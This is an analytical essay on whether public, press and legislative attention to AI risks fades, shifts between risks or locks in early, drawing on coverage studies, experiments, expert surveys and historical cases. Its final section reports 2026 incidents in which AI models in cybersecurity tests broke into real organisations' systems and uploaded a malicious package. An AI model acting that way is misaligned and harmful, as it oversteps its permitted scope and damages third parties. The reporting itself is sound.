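Some loss of share was unavoidable because the total number of incidents in the AI Incident Database grew. If the two wrongful arrests a year that the American Civil Liberties Union documented had all entered the database, they would have made up 1.3 per cent of its incidents in 2023 and 0.9 per cent in 2024. Their share would have fallen by about a third with no change in the number of arrests or in reporters' willingness to cover them.

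The steady number of known cases is less reassuring if police use was growing, as the reported doubling of searches on one commercial system suggests. Known cases per search would then have fallen. Part of the reason could be that cases became less likely to be reported, since suspects can't complain about face recognition if they never learn that police used it.

The fall in discrimination reports in 2025 slightly supports the view that scrutiny is fading, because that category includes some false matches. But the category is broad, and fewer complaints about biased hiring software could also explain the fall. Police surveillance more broadly is still in the news. On 1 December 2026, the OECD monitor listed the arrest of an Indiana state trooper accused of using a licence-plate reader to track her ex-husband's car.

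The evidence shows that face recognition became a smaller part of a larger subject, but not that journalists would ignore a wrongful arrest today that they would have covered in 2020. Testing that would require a list of such arrests from court records, including those that never made the news, and a count of the stories about each. Atherton's warning, in Booth's article, that existing harms must not become "part of the background noise" is reasonable, but nobody has shown that this has happened with face recognition.

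### How categories change the ranking

Which risks appear to get the most attention depends on how researchers group them, as two studies by the same team show. Both used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to find and classify the negative effects of AI mentioned in English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed 16,312 articles from 27 countries. Societal risks, such as job losses and political manipulation, appeared in 50.6 per cent of them, legal and rights-related risks in 32.9 per cent, cognitive risks in 14.2 per cent, content safety risks in 8.3 per cent, existential risks in 7.2 per cent and environmental risks in 1.9 per cent. The percentages add up to more than 100 because an article can mention several risks.

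*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) classifies 12,385 articles from six countries using seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines dozens of earlier lists of AI risks. Some risks ranked very differently from country to country.

| Risk | *Global Perspectives* | *Informing AI Risk Assessment* |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental damage | Separate category, last of six (1.9%) | Grouped with jobs and inequality in the largest category (37.3% of US articles) |
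| Privacy | Grouped with discrimination and copyright in the second-largest category (32.9%) | Grouped with security, second to last of seven |
| Human extinction | Separate category, fifth of six (7.2%) | Grouped with technical failures (20.0% of US articles) |
| Over-reliance on AI | Grouped with mental health and loss of creativity, third of six (14.2%) | Grouped with loss of human control over decisions, last of seven (9.3%) |

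Environmental damage ranked at the bottom in the first study and at the top in the second because the second study grouped it with jobs. People could accurately cite these studies for opposite claims about whether the press neglects the environment. The first study's narrower category is the better guide to coverage of environmental damage, since the broad one combines a rarely covered risk with one covered very often.

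In the first study, the team defined 12 categories but reported only the six that GPT-4o could identify reliably enough. The omitted categories included system and operational risks, which covers safety and performance failures. Many driverless car crashes would probably belong there, so the ranking could not show how prominent such crashes were.

In the second study, the largest category overall, socioeconomic and environmental risks, came first only in the United States and South Africa. Malicious use came first in Britain, Australia, India and Israel. The overall ranking matches the American one because American outlets supplied 7,893 of the 12,385 articles.

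The same label can cover opposite complaints. Discrimination and toxicity came up in 36.1 per cent of articles in right-leaning American outlets, compared with 24.9 per cent in left-leaning ones. The right-leaning outlets reported, for example, that Google's Gemini had depicted the American founding fathers as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets covered biased mortgage decisions and the arrest of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant when a face recognition tool wrongly matched her to a carjacking suspect. A rise in the share of discrimination stories would not necessarily have meant more scrutiny of wrongful arrests.

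Neither study can show that attention moved between risks, because each combines nearly three years of articles into a single set of percentages. Both also excluded most of the articles their searches returned, largely because of paywalls and broken links. Paywalled newspapers may cover AI differently from free sites.

### Growth, with a different mix

Scrutiny of AI seems to have grown rather than faded. Reported incidents in the AI Incident Database increased 2.4-fold between 2023 and 2025, and American concern about AI stayed at the level it reached in 2023. The European count is the strongest evidence of decline, but it may partly reflect a change in vocabulary.

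Scrutiny may not have grown as fast as AI use. The share of Americans using ChatGPT more than doubled over roughly the same period as the rise in incidents, but the number of users understates exposure. People may also hold more conversations than before, use several products, or depend on systems they never see. If total use grew faster than the 2.4-fold rise in reported incidents, which seems likely, there were fewer reports of harm for each use. That could mean AI had become safer, or that more of its harms went unreported.

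Changing shares alone don't establish that one risk displaced another. Shares must add up to 100 per cent, so when reports of deepfakes multiply, slower-growing risks lose share even if their own coverage doesn't fall. Self-driving cars lost share while their coverage probably grew, but displacement by deepfakes would have reduced that coverage. Discrimination is a better candidate because the number of reports fell, though annual totals can't show whether this happened because attention moved to other risks.

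## Does attention to one AI risk come at the expense of another?

Some critics of the AI industry argue that warnings about human extinction draw attention away from harms AI is already doing, so they would not be surprised that reports of discrimination fell. In May 2026 the linguist Emily Bender told the BBC that AI companies were telling people to "look over here" and ignore the environmental destruction and exploited workers (reprinted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026). Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* claims that attention, resources and even regulation are shifting towards a danger that remains theoretical. In September the science writer Philip Ball made the same complaint in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), and Gary Marcus wrote in *No, Anderson Cooper,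 AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that the constant focus on such scenarios had made things worse.

Some versions of this argument are milder. In *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), the campaign group AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously but objects to the "outsized attention" that superintelligence gets while existing models urgently need governing. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argues that more urgent harms should come first, especially because researchers have limited resources.

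According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, people who work to prevent an AI catastrophe have long feared the opposite, that taking up everyday concerns would come at the expense of extinction risk and might push it out of legislation altogether. Anton Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, predicted that causes with wider appeal, such as jobs, the environment and resentment of technology companies, would take over any popular movement for AI safety.

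Both sides assume that attention to one risk comes at the expense of attention to another. The law scholars Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) reply in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that regulators should deal with both present and future risks. That may be good advice, but it doesn't show that regulators have time for both.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, argue that critics who call extinction talk a distraction need to show that each of its supposed effects is happening, that extinction talk caused it, and that it draws attention or resources away from present harms. For example, critics say that extinction talk attracts investment by making AI sound powerful. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, and the money could pay for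 work on both kinds of risk. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they accept that there may be some trade-offs. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

One AI risk could displace another in people's worries, in news coverage or in a legislature's schedule, and we may learn little about the others from evidence about one of these. A parliamentary committee with time for only one hearing may have to choose between unemployment and extinction, though a voter can easily worry about both.

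### A person's worries

The best evidence on individuals comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with short introductory texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

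Participants then rated various outcomes on up to three measures: whether AI was capable of causing them, how likely they were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table gives the effect of reading the extinction headlines, in points on the rating scale. A dagger marks effects that remained statistically significant after correction for the large number of tests.

| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
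|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28† | – | +0.25† |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18† | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

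The headlines made people somewhat more likely to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in Study 1 they slightly increased it. Participants in Study 3 considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they read.

Only one result favours the distraction argument: the drop of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. Study 3, which was larger and had participants rate every statement instead of one picked at random, found no such drop. Its published figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.18 to +0.40, so a fall of 0.42 among Americans looks unlikely. But half of the participants in Study 2 were British and everyone in Study 3 was American, so Study 3 can't rule out an effect in Britain.

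These experiments tested a single exposure to five headlines, whereas critics worry about years of coverage. Participants could also give every risk a high rating, since rating one higher didn't require rating another lower. The study didn't measure news space, funding or legislative time, where giving more to one risk may well mean giving less to another. Its title says that extinction narratives "do not distract", but in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

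The COVID-19 pandemic was a much longer and stronger distraction. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues found in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (2023) that the pandemic drew attention away from climate change in the United States, Italy and China but did not make people worry less about it.

Other research on the pandemic seems to conflict with this, mainly because it treats attention as a measure of worry. *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* found fewer tweets about climate change when COVID-19 cases and deaths were higher, and took this as a sign that people can only worry so much. CU Boulder's *Waning attention climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects* (2020) cites a Gallup poll in which the share of Americans naming climate change as the country's most important problem fell from 5 to 2 per cent, but that question measures salience, not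 how concerned people are.

Attention may still affect worry in the long run. The same article describes experiments by Kellen Mrkva in which people came to see a hazard as more severe after directing their attention to it a few times, for a few seconds each. If the reverse is also true, a risk that stays out of the news for years might come to seem less serious. An experiment with one set of headlines would not detect such a gradual change.

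### The Seismic message test

Hoes and Gilardi measured concern, which doesn't always lead to action. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which warnings would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a politician. Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, and all four openly want to mobilise the public to demand AI regulation.

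In an October 2025 survey, 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. Messages about jobs did best on average, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last. Even among 18- to 24-year-olds, existential risk ranked only fourth of the six.

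This format forces a choice, so a theme can come last even if it persuades many people. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a subject, and one unpopular message about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health. Choosing a message in a survey is also much easier than contacting a politician. In the group's focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

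The ranking fits the campaigners' strategy of winning support through everyday concerns and then pushing for rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks. They take extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want it ranked last. If the result is right, extinction warnings are unlikely to distract most Americans from jobs, and it seems more plausible that everyday harms will distract them from catastrophe. But the survey didn't test that either, since it didn't measure whether reading about jobs made people less concerned about extinction.

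### The news agenda

A small study of Swedish newspapers, *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024), provides some evidence about public debate. It found 318 opinion pieces published between 2000 and October 2023 that mentioned AI, but only 74 that were really about it. Of these, 31 argued mainly about short-term risks, such as unreliable face recognition, 11 argued mainly about hypothetical or existential risks, and 32 made no central argument about risk. After ChatGPT appeared, pieces about both kinds of risk became more common, and those about short-term risks increased the most.

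If coverage of extinction had displaced coverage of present harms, we would expect pieces about present harms to become rarer, or at least to increase more slowly. But 11 articles are too few to settle much, and opinion pieces may differ from news reports. One of the researchers had also taken a side in the dispute by co-writing a piece in the sample whose title translates as "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems", though a colleague classified that piece.

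News coverage of extinction also seems too limited to have displaced much reporting on other risks, since *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* found existential risks in far fewer articles than societal risks. And coverage of AI as a whole was growing quickly, so a new story about extinction didn't have to replace one about biased software.

A better test would check whether coverage of other AI harms dropped below its usual level after a sudden burst of extinction news. Erich Grunewald ran a similar check on Google searches in 2023, and Swoboda and colleagues rely on it heavily. Grunewald works in AI governance and has said he is closer to the people who focus on extinction. He looked at the spring of 2023, when the pause letter and a statement on extinction risk signed by leading AI scientists and executives were widely publicized. Afterwards, searches for "algorithmic bias", "AI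 ethics" and "copyright" were higher than before, although searches for lethal autonomous weapons were lower.

Interest in AI as a whole was rising, which could have hidden some displacement, so Grunewald used a statistical model to separate the effect of interest in extinction from that of interest in AI generally. For ten of the 14 topics, people and organisations he checked, he could not distinguish the effect from zero. The other four showed mixed results. When searches about extinction rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a series normally varies), searches for copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations and searches for "AI ethics" by 0.1. Searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3, and for Emily Bender by 0.4. He called this weak evidence because the model probably left out other influences on what people search for.

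Nobody seems to have repeated this analysis with newer data. The closest equivalent is a set of charts by Trippenbach and colleagues, which track worldwide searches until September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" remained low, but they rose in August 2025 after reports about the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California. Searches for "AI suicide" rose much more, and searches for "AI regulation" also increased. In this case, interest in a present harm and interest in extinction grew together, though the charts don't show whether one caused the other.

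### A legislature's calendar

Concern about one AI risk is most likely to displace concern about another in legislatures and funding bodies, because they have fixed hours and budgets, but the evidence is also thinnest there. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

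Grunewald also looked for signs of displacement in policy and funding. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023 after months of publicity about extinction, still dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. At the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted days later, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to extinction. Grunewald considered this only weak evidence of displacement, because an international summit is a natural place to discuss global dangers.

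Groups working on present harms did not seem to be losing funding. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, or about $440,000 a year. Its 2021 grant had been worth about $114,000 a year. But foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so Ford may have decided on the 2023 grant before the publicity about extinction risk.

Swoboda and colleagues add an example from California. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems, and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. This is the opposite of what the distraction argument predicts. But it doesn't show how legislators divided their time, since they also had to debate the vetoed bill. A proper test would measure the hearings, drafting and staff hours given to each risk, and check whether an increase for one led to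 a cut for another. No one seems to have done this for AI.

Members of parliament may also respond to different warnings than the public does. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a campaigner's essay, credits a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI with persuading more than a hundred parliamentarians to back AI safety measures by talking about extinction, but advises against using that message with the public. In Sweden, by contrast, Bruinsma and colleagues examined 14 opinion pieces by politicians and found none about long-term risk. Parliaments could therefore differ widely in how much time they spend on extinction, whatever voters think.

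Child safety has become the main example for people who fear that AI's present harms will draw attention away from catastrophic risks. American politicians were under pressure to act after a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide that ChatGPT had allegedly encouraged. Leicht warned in *AI & Child Safety* that they might settle for age checks and special modes for children. He thought these would work badly and use up political momentum that could have produced broader rules for advanced AI.

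Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* predicts the opposite. An early version of a California bill on children's use of AI would have required safety audits of AI models. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media, which lobbied for it, thinks such testing could also help with dangers such as AI-assisted weapons. The legislature passed a weaker version, which Governor Newsom vetoed.

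Much of this disagreement depends on the remedy. An age check does nothing about a model that can help someone design a weapon, so a committee that spends time on age checks has less time for work on weapons. An audit before release could cover both risks. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public anger about everyday harms will lead to audits and similar measures, but they admit that campaigns could stop at parental controls.

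Some votes affect several AI risks at once. In 2025 the US Senate rejected a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, which could have blocked rules on biased software as well as rules on catastrophic risks. According to Leicht, popular support for regulation helped persuade 99 senators to vote against the moratorium. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who once believed the distraction argument, said in 2025 that he had been wrong. He thought people worried about catastrophe and people worried about present harms had often benefited from each other's policy efforts, even though they were generally unwilling to work together.

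## Does early attention fix on lesser harms?

Many of the state laws that the Senate vote protected deal with harms people had already seen, such as fake sexual images and misleading election videos. According to the lock-in claim, laws like these keep officials spending time and money on those harms after more dangerous uses of AI have appeared. The claim would be wrong if early attention settled on grave harms in the first place, or if laws that began with one harm expanded to cover others.

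### How early cases could shape later rules

A scandal over deepfakes gives legislators a specific harm to regulate. They write a statute that defines it, and an agency hires specialists who build a database to track it. When a different harm appears, the database may have no place to record it, and the staff may have no legal power to ask companies about it. If next year's budget depends on the database, the money goes to the old harm again.

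Social scientists call this kind of persistence path dependence. The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) that it is especially strong in politics, because public institutions face little competition and their designers often make them hard to change.

Early neglect of a harm can last when an agency assigns staff according to the cases they find. Suppose an agency has nine inspectors looking for harmful deepfakes and one looking for damage by AI agents. Each harm causes 100 cases a year, and each inspector finds 5 per cent of the cases in their field, so the agency finds 45 deepfake cases and 5 agent cases. If it divides each year's ten posts in proportion to the previous year's findings, the split stays at nine to one indefinitely, even though the two harms are equally common.

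Now suppose that agents start causing 300 cases a year. The lone inspector finds 15, and the split of inspectors moves to 7.5 and 2.5, then to five each, then to 2.5 and 7.5. In this example, one inspector is enough for the agency to correct the allocation within three years once the neglected harm becomes the larger one. If nobody had been looking for damage by agents at the start, the agency would have found no cases and never assigned anyone.

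Real agencies also respond to voters. In 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency published *Unfinished Business*, in which about 75 of its managers and experts ranked 31 environmental problems. The agency's priorities matched public concern better than they matched the experts' ranking. The agency put a lot of effort into hazardous waste sites after scandals such as Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls built beside a chemical dump, although the experts did not rank these sites near the top. It put little effort into indoor radon, which the experts ranked high.

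This is probably the clearest example of an agency whose priorities differed from its own experts' view of the risks. But the experts ranked the risk that remained under existing controls, so waste sites may have ranked lower partly because spending had already reduced the risk from them. Any comparison of attention with severity has this problem, including comparisons for AI.

### Nuclear regulators and the largest pipe

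In the late 1960s and early 1970s the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated American reactors, concentrated on one kind of accident, in which the largest pipe in the cooling system snaps, water pours from both ends, and the core melts unless emergency pumps flood it very quickly. Hearings on whether the emergency systems would work ran from 1972 into 1973. Regulators wrote detailed rules for surviving such a break, engineers wrote computer programs to simulate it, and the government built a test reactor in Idaho largely to study it. Regulators and the industry assumed that a plant able to survive the largest break could also survive smaller ones.

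The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), directed by the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen, listed chains of failures that could melt a reactor's core and estimated the probability of each. It put the total probability of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Small leaks, equipment failures during routine disturbances and human error contributed more to the risk than a large pipe break did.

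In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis criticised the study for understating its uncertainty. The group also complained that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over regulation in 1975, had not adjusted its research and rules to reflect the findings about small leaks and human error.

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve at Three Mile Island stuck open and let cooling water escape. The emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators misread a gauge, thought the system held too much water, and cut the flow. About half the core melted. A valve of the same type had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, and operators there had made the same mistake. They caught it after about 20 minutes, with the reactor running at low power. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors had urged the company to warn its other customers, but no warning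 reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

The presidential commission that investigated the accident, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, faulted regulators for concentrating on large breaks. A large break happens so fast that only automatic equipment can respond, so regulators had examined the equipment. They had paid much less attention to operators' training and instructions, which matter in a small leak because it develops slowly enough for people to make things better or worse.

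This is a case of lock-in, because the rules, test facilities and expertise all reflected an early concern that better evidence had already challenged. But regulators had focused on the most dramatic accident they could imagine and neglected one that sounded minor. Their early work was also useful. The commission concluded that the accident would have been fairly insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

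### What biologists left out at Asilomar

In February 1975 nearly 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California to discuss recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. Some of them had called for a pause in certain experiments the year before. They feared that a modified bacterium might escape from a laboratory and spread disease, and they agreed to match the strictness of containment to the estimated danger of each experiment. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) based its 1976 guidelines on this principle.

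The organisers had deliberately kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. Paul Berg, the biochemist who led them, later explained that time was short and that such applications still seemed remote. But most participants did not know that the Soviet Union was setting up a secret programme that would later use genetic engineering to develop biological weapons.

Three later developments suggest how firmly the early focus held. The NIH began relaxing its containment rules in 1978, as evidence grew that most of the experiments were safer than biologists had feared. Ethical questions returned within about a decade, when the NIH committee that oversaw recombinant DNA also began to review proposals for human gene therapy. Misuse took much longer to get attention. It was 2004 before a committee of the US National Research Council proposed a general system for reviewing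 research that could help someone make a weapon, and the government adopted a policy on such research in 2012.

Asilomar is hard to blame for all of that delay. A treaty banning biological weapons took effect a month after the meeting, so diplomats were already responsible for the subject, although the treaty included no inspections. The 2004 committee also wanted the local biosafety committees that the NIH guidelines had created to review risky experiments first. Those committees were built for the earlier concern, but they were useful for the later one because they already had members and procedures in every major research university.

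### Comparing AI coverage with experts' rankings

Testing the lock-in claim for AI requires a severity ranking that doesn't come from the news. The best available is from a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see each other's reasons before revising their answers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 specialists from 37 countries between September and November 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Each specialist rated only risks in their own field, by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, catastrophe, covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

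The experts expected the five risks in the table below to cause the most severe harm if organisations took no additional precautions. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) uses the same list of 24 risks to classify 684 enacted and proposed federal documents on AI with activity between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. The last column counts the documents that describe specific measures against each risk, typically in a paragraph or more.

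| Risk | Experts' probability of catastrophe by 2030 | Federal documents that mention it | With specific measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities of AI systems | 21.5% | 123 | 40 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 112 | 48 |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 21 | 1 |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 251 | 41 |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 91 | 25 |

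Toxic content, which includes hate speech, pornography and child abuse material, appeared in only 38 of the documents, 17 of which described specific measures. Federal lawmakers and officials wrote about weapons and cyberattacks roughly three times as often as they wrote about toxic content, the opposite of what the lock-in claim predicts. Four of the five risks the experts considered most severe also received substantial attention.

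The fifth, concentration of power, was almost absent. Hung and colleagues suggest that risks like this one receive little attention because they involve many interests and disputes over who should get what. They think privacy and computer security receive more because regulators already have categories for them. That fits the lock-in mechanism, and the security of AI systems was the most frequently mentioned risk, appearing in 332 documents. But only 22 per cent of those documents included specific measures, compared with 45 per cent of the documents on toxic content, so a familiar category seems to get a risk mentioned without ensuring that documents include measures to address it.

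A new kind of risk can also receive very little attention. Only nine documents mentioned the dangers of AI agents interacting with each other, for example by colluding or setting off a chain of failures, and only one described specific measures.

The documents also tended to concern parts of society that the federal government runs itself. National security appeared in 415 and public administration in 392, but finance appeared in only 93, even though the experts gave it the highest possible vulnerability rating for 17 of the 24 risks. However, the collection mostly leaves out general laws, under which banks are heavily regulated.

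These counts have several weaknesses. A minor bill counts as much as a major executive order. A language model classified the documents, after human experts had checked several models on only six documents. MIT's *AI Governance Map*, which draws on the same classifications, warns that the model misinterpreted one category, "governance failure". An appendix to the federal study swaps the descriptions of fraud and of weapons and cyberattacks. If the model used the swapped descriptions, the count for weapons and cyberattacks would be 160 instead of 112, and the contrast with toxic content would be larger.

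The experts' ranking is uncertain too. The top five risks had average severity scores between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale, so their order means very little. As few as 34 people rated some risks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) points out that the probabilities can't be added together because the risks overlap.

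The ranking is also not fully independent of public attention, because experts read the news. Over-reliance on AI came 20th of 24 risks in severity, but eighth when experts were asked which three risks worried them most. Saeri and colleagues suggest that this could reflect how prominent the risk was to people outside the field, or concerns that the severity scale didn't capture.

News coverage is harder to compare with the ranking because researchers sorted it differently. In the study by Allaham and colleagues, the content safety category includes both child abuse material and chatbots' instructions for building chemical or biological weapons, so we can't tell from the category's share of coverage which of the two the press covered more.

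Press coverage and expert concern match better in other categories. Economic risks appeared in about 25 per cent of the articles, and deception and manipulation, especially in politics, appeared in 18.5 per cent. The experts gave inequality and unemployment an 11 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe even if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions. Disinformation and surveillance ranked third among the risks that worried them most. Although the articles date from 2022 to 2024 and the survey from late 2025, there is little sign that the press had settled on subjects experts thought trivial.

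### State laws

State legislation looks more like lock-in. By the end of 2025 nearly every American state had passed a law on deepfakes, usually about sexual images or elections. About half a dozen had passed laws on chatbots that act as companions or offer mental health support, some with special protections for children. Only California and New York had passed laws aimed at catastrophic risks from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Mengesha and colleagues note that both laws apply to only a handful of developers, and New York's takes effect in 2027.

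Counting laws overstates the difference in priority. Every state has its own criminal code, so banning fake sexual images nationwide through state law takes 50 statutes, many of them short additions to existing crimes. But a frontier developer is unlikely to build separate models for California and Nevada, so one large state's law can influence the whole industry, and a second state's law adds less.

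The order in which states acted is better evidence. California passed laws on election and sexual deepfakes in 2019, and in 2025 it became the first state to pass a frontier law, a year after Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter one. If early laws locked legislatures into the issues they covered, California should have been slow to take up catastrophic risks. New York had also legislated on deepfakes and companion chatbots before it passed its frontier law. These states may be unusual, because they have many technology companies or can afford expert legislative staff. But in both cases, working on one AI harm didn't prevent work on another, and it may have taught legislators enough to continue.

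Lock-in would be easier to see in states that passed a deepfake law and then stopped. Many did, though they may have stopped because they expected California or Congress to deal with the rest. Telling these explanations apart would require records of the bills each legislature considered and its stated reasons for dropping them.

Slow lawmaking could also leave lawmakers working on old harms. Hung and colleagues found that enacted federal measures took up to 664 days to pass, while fewer than 100 days separated two versions of OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. But their examples are poor evidence that this delay is dangerous, because the measure that took 664 days concerned a research fellowship in flood forecasting, and another set up AI training for government buyers. Congress may act faster on matters it considers urgent.

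### The EU AI Act's change of scope

The European Union's AI Act began with a structure that could have made it a clear example of lock-in. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems mainly by use. It banned a few uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring by public authorities, and placed strict duties on "high-risk" uses, such as sifting job applications or assessing creditworthiness. Most other systems had few duties or none. The proposal had no rules for a general-purpose model that could sift applications, write poetry and find flaws in software, because the Commission had assumed that each system had an intended purpose.

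EU member states began to discuss general-purpose AI systems in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT. Their negotiating position of December 2022 included these systems, and in June 2023 the European Parliament proposed duties for the developers of "foundation models", the large models on which other companies build products. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules that autumn, partly to protect their own AI companies. The final deal, in December 2023, included a chapter on all general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

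So the law's scope changed substantially in less than three years. The final Act scheduled the rules for general-purpose models to apply from August 2025, a year before most of the rules for high-risk uses. But the timing was lucky, because ChatGPT appeared while the text was still under negotiation and lawmakers could add a chapter to the draft. If the Act had passed in 2022, they would have had to reopen a finished law when companies were already spending money to comply.

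Because of its original structure, the Act still mainly covers things that companies sell or put into use, as most European product law does, and it exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. That exemption made sense for a hiring program, which can't reject anyone until an employer uses it, but makes less sense for a model that can damage other people's computers while its developer is still testing it, as several did in 2026.

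### Water for data centres

Some people think data-centre water use attracts far more concern than the harm justifies. The dispute began largely when *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) estimated that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, used about 10 to 50 millilitres of water per medium-length answer. In 2025 Google reported that a typical text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.26 millilitres, about five drops.

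The estimates differ by a factor of roughly 40 to 190, but they measure different things. Google's models and equipment were several years newer. Li, Yang and colleagues also counted the water that power stations use to generate the electricity, while Google counted only water used at its data centres. Shaolei Ren, who co-wrote the earlier study, criticised Google for leaving the rest out.

Total water use is more useful to know than use per answer, since small amounts can add up. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres, most of whose work was not AI, consumed 66 billion litres directly in 2023. Power stations used around 800 billion more to supply their electricity. The US Geological Survey put all American water withdrawals in 2015 at about 322 billion gallons a day, or some 445 trillion litres a year. The data centres' direct use was about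 0.015 per cent of that, or about 0.2 per cent with power stations included. These percentages understate data centres' share of the water consumed, because much of the water that other users withdraw returns to rivers, while the data-centre figures count only water that is lost, mostly by evaporation.

Opponents of data centres usually worry about a particular town. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021, according to The Oregonian. The city had gone to court to keep the figure from the newspaper. A low national figure for water use is little comfort to people who share a reservoir with a data centre, and they can't judge the risk if the local numbers are secret.

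Concern about the water used by each chatbot answer seems to exceed the harm, but there is little evidence that it dominates news coverage or the law. Allaham and colleagues rarely found environmental risks in the articles they studied. Such risks appeared in 38 of the 684 federal documents, and two of those 38 described specific measures. Environmental harm was, however, one of the five risks to which Saeri and colleagues' experts gave more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe even with precautions, though only 34 of the experts claimed expertise in it. Their category also covered carbon emissions, energy and materials, so someone who dismisses all environmental concern about AI because each answer uses little water would be disagreeing with those experts.

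### The response to the 2026 break-ins

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic found no attempt to hide these actions, but it judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

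CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) that Meta had confirmed a similar incident, and Google later confirmed that Gemini had entered real companies' systems.

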